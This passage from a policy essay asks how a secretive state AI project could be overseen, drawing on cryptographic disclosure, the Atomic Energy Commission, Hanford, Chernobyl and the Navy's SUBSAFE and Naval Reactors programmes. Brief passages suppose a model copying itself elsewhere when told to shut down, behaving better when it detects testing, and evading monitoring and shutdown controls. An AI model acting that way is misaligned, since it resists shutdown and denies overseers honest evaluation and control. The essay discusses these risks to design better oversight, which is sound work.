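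The case for secrecy is strong here. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to break codes. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so keeping an attack secret for even one year could protect many people.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for care about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few labs. Two rival companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which supports her argument, though she has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

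An older case supports both sides. In the 1970s, IBM's designers strengthened the American encryption standard DES against a powerful attack and kept the attack secret at the NSA's request. The secret lasted well over a decade, until academic researchers published the attack around 1990, and DES was protected against it throughout. Today's labs probably can't expect such a secret to last nearly as long, because several of them have models that can do this kind of mathematics.

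Secrecy also makes a finding harder to check. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that some attacks are easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key, but that a subtle speed-up is harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof can mislead if the theorem is badly worded, and it often takes human experts to notice the mistake.

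Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, reports that in November, before publishing, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its less dangerous findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum cryptography. A review group of respected cryptographers then found no practical break in the standards in use.

Even so, rumours got ahead of the experts. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* recounts how Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a paper's title in scrambled form, and somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning.

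The NSA then called the labs' discoveries a "significant threat", while a statement it issued the same day with two other agencies said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A threat can be serious without being immediate, but outsiders could not examine the evidence to decide how worried to be. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell to a two-year low.

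The NSA also has two jobs that can conflict, protecting American communications and breaking foreign ones. Seeing a new attack first would help it do both. If it kept an attack secret to use for spying, everyone who relied on the weak system would remain exposed. It has instead urged people to upgrade, but a rule shouldn't depend on the agency always making that choice.

VandeHei describes a wider practice, "like a secret regulatory regime", in which the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He thinks the government handled the encryption problem smartly. But if one of those models was badly aligned, other developers may never learn what went wrong. If the only concern with all of them was that they were good at hacking, the public may wrongly believe that the review checks for alignment.

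### Secrets inside private labs

Voluntary implementation doesn't avoid this problem, because private labs also keep secrets. The companies found the cryptographic weaknesses with models that the public couldn't use. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months in 2026, and rivals and universities can't test a model while it is held back. Unreleased models are often the ones that matter most for alignment, because the lab's staff may already be using them to build the next ones.

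Commercial secrets are easier to uncover than state secrets, though. Engineers change jobs, plaintiffs can demand documents, and California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. In a classified project, an employee who told a journalist about a dangerous model could go to prison. The government could also ask a judge to dismiss a lawsuit that might expose state secrets. A classified project would therefore probably guard its model weights better than a lab does, but it could also hide its failures for longer.

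### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once let one agency build, promote and regulate a dangerous technology. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), a 1946 law gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran. Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, and the AEC then had to make weapons, encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards.

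The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to ensure safety without imposing requirements so heavy that they would inhibit the industry's growth, according to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An agency with both aims has a reason to avoid bad news. In the mid-1960s, the AEC's scientists updated an estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident and got alarming results, which the agency didn't release until 1973. At public hearings in the early 1970s, some experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its rules for emergency cooling systems.

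The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* says that both supporters and opponents of nuclear power came to think the double role undermined the AEC's credibility. President Gerald Ford signed a law to break up the agency on October 11, 1974, and two successors began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over civilian regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

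In 1979, after the jobs had been separated, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator, the NRC. An AI regulator that hired most of its staff from a state project might inherit the project's attitudes in the same way.

### Hanford and Chernobyl

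The 1974 reform also left a large gap. The NRC regulated civilian nuclear activities, so the agency that ran the plants making material for nuclear weapons continued to supervise them. A state AI project built for national security would resemble those plants more than a civilian power station.

The Hanford site in Washington State began making plutonium in 1944. It released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, mostly in its first few years, and people downwind drank milk from cows that grazed on contaminated grass. In one secret experiment in December 1949, operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies. The neighbours learned the scale of the releases only in 1986, when the Department of Energy made public some 19,000 pages of records after pressure from residents and journalists.

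A federally funded study of about 3,400 people later found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, so the harm to health may have been smaller than many residents feared. But the site was clearly damaged. Hanford still has about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, and officials believe dozens of them have leaked. Congress didn't create an independent safety board for the weapons plants until 1988, more than four decades after the plants started operating.

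At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, secrecy kept a warning about the reactor's control rods from its operators. The rods were supposed to stop the nuclear reaction, but they had graphite sections that could briefly increase it as the rods entered the core. Engineers saw this effect in 1983 during tests at a similar plant in Lithuania. The designers told other plants that they would make changes but didn't fix the reactors in time, and the operators on duty on April 26, 1986 didn't understand the danger. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded seconds later.

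That August, Soviet officials told international experts that the operators were mainly to blame. In 1992, after more information had emerged, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their report and put much more weight on the reactor's design. They also criticised the weak Soviet regulator. Nobody outside the Soviet nuclear establishment had the power to insist on a repair.

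An AI project could repeat this mistake fairly easily. Suppose one team finds that a shutdown command sometimes makes a model copy itself elsewhere before it stops. If the project's leaders consider the finding too sensitive to share, operators at another data centre might use the command in an emergency without knowing the risk, as the Chernobyl operators did with theirs.

### Two Navy programmes with a better record

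State control and secrecy don't always end badly. On April 10, 1963, the American submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a failed pipe joint had probably let in seawater. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the submarine had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard used ultrasound to test only as many as it could without delaying the ship. It tested 145, and 14% of those were substandard.

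The Navy then created a programme called SUBSAFE, with a deliberately narrow purpose: to keep water out of a submarine and to get it back to the surface if water came in. It works roughly like this:

1. A project manager is responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule.
2. A separate technical authority sets the safety requirements. The manager may choose only among options that this authority accepts.
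3. Builders must keep objective evidence, such as measurements and test records, for every part that the programme covers.
4. Another office audits the evidence. The Navy certifies the submarine only when the evidence is complete, and later repairs have to meet the same standard.

Sullivan said the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification. The cause is still disputed.

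The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines had already become safer before it began. Between the Second World War and the start of the programme, the Navy lost only three submarines outside combat, or about one every six years. At that rate, it would still have lost about ten more by now. Better designs and navigation probably explain some of the improvement, but SUBSAFE likely explains a good deal of it.

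Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, also has a strong record. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia studied both programmes as models for NASA. It reported that Naval Reactors had over 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident, and the Navy's count has since passed 7,000. If accidents are independent and equally likely each year, 7,000 years without one gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about

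$$\frac{3}{7{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}300}$$

per reactor-year. That is impressive, but it wouldn't by itself prove that the reactors met the civilian goal of less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years.

The office's first leader, Admiral Hyman Rickover, ran it for more than three decades. His successors serve for eight years, far longer than most admirals spend in a job, so they are usually still there if one of their decisions turns out to be wrong. The Columbia board also praised the office for encouraging minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for objections themselves.

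The Soviet Navy was just as secretive and state-run as the American programmes, but it had several serious reactor accidents, including one during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people. The American safety record therefore seems to owe more to how the programmes worked than to secrecy or state control.

The Navy's submarine programs have had failures of their own. In 1985, the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts worth tens of thousands of dollars from a submarine builder. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. Prosecutors didn't claim that any hull had failed, but the fraud shows that a system that relies on written evidence can go wrong for decades if someone fabricates the evidence.

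### What an AI project could copy

The independent technical authority would be the easiest feature to copy. A project could have one official responsible for the schedule and another, with separate staff and budget, who decided which training methods were acceptable. If such a project were considering Northgate's three-week method, the scheduling official could ask for it but couldn't approve it. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety board, audit team and dissent channel would serve a similar purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a separate team for each approach to alignment, which might replace a little of the disagreement that rival labs provide.

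Long tenure is easy to write into law but riskier for AI. A leader with an eight-year term could resist pressure to hurry but would also be harder to remove if he favoured a mistaken method or used the models to gain power. It would be safer to give the long term to the technical authority and keep the project's overall leader easier to replace.

Certification is much harder to copy. Engineers knew how strong a pipe joint had to be and could test it. Nobody has comparable measurements for alignment, and an AI model, unlike a joint, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

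A project could certify narrower claims, as SUBSAFE does. Inspectors could check that the weights are hard to steal, that monitoring covers every copy of the model, and that operators can shut every copy down. These checks would be worth doing, but they would protect people only while the model can't defeat the controls. A more capable model might find a way around them that the inspectors hadn't considered.

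The Navy also changed its reactors slowly. It tried a sodium-cooled reactor in one submarine in the 1950s, replaced it after a couple of years, and then kept to water-cooled designs, so each new reactor could build on evidence from similar ones. Frontier labs replace their models every few months, and each new model may behave in ways the last one didn't. To get the Navy's kind of evidence, a project would have to build far fewer models and study each one for much longer, which people running a project meant to beat China would find very hard to accept.

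The project should also give some outsiders access. Naval Reactors regulates itself, but it has sent reactor designs to civilian nuclear safety experts for review. An AI project could likewise give clearances to evaluators who don't work for it and let them report to Congress as well as to its leaders. It could also publish the number of serious incidents without describing them, since even that much information would have helped people who lived near Hanford.
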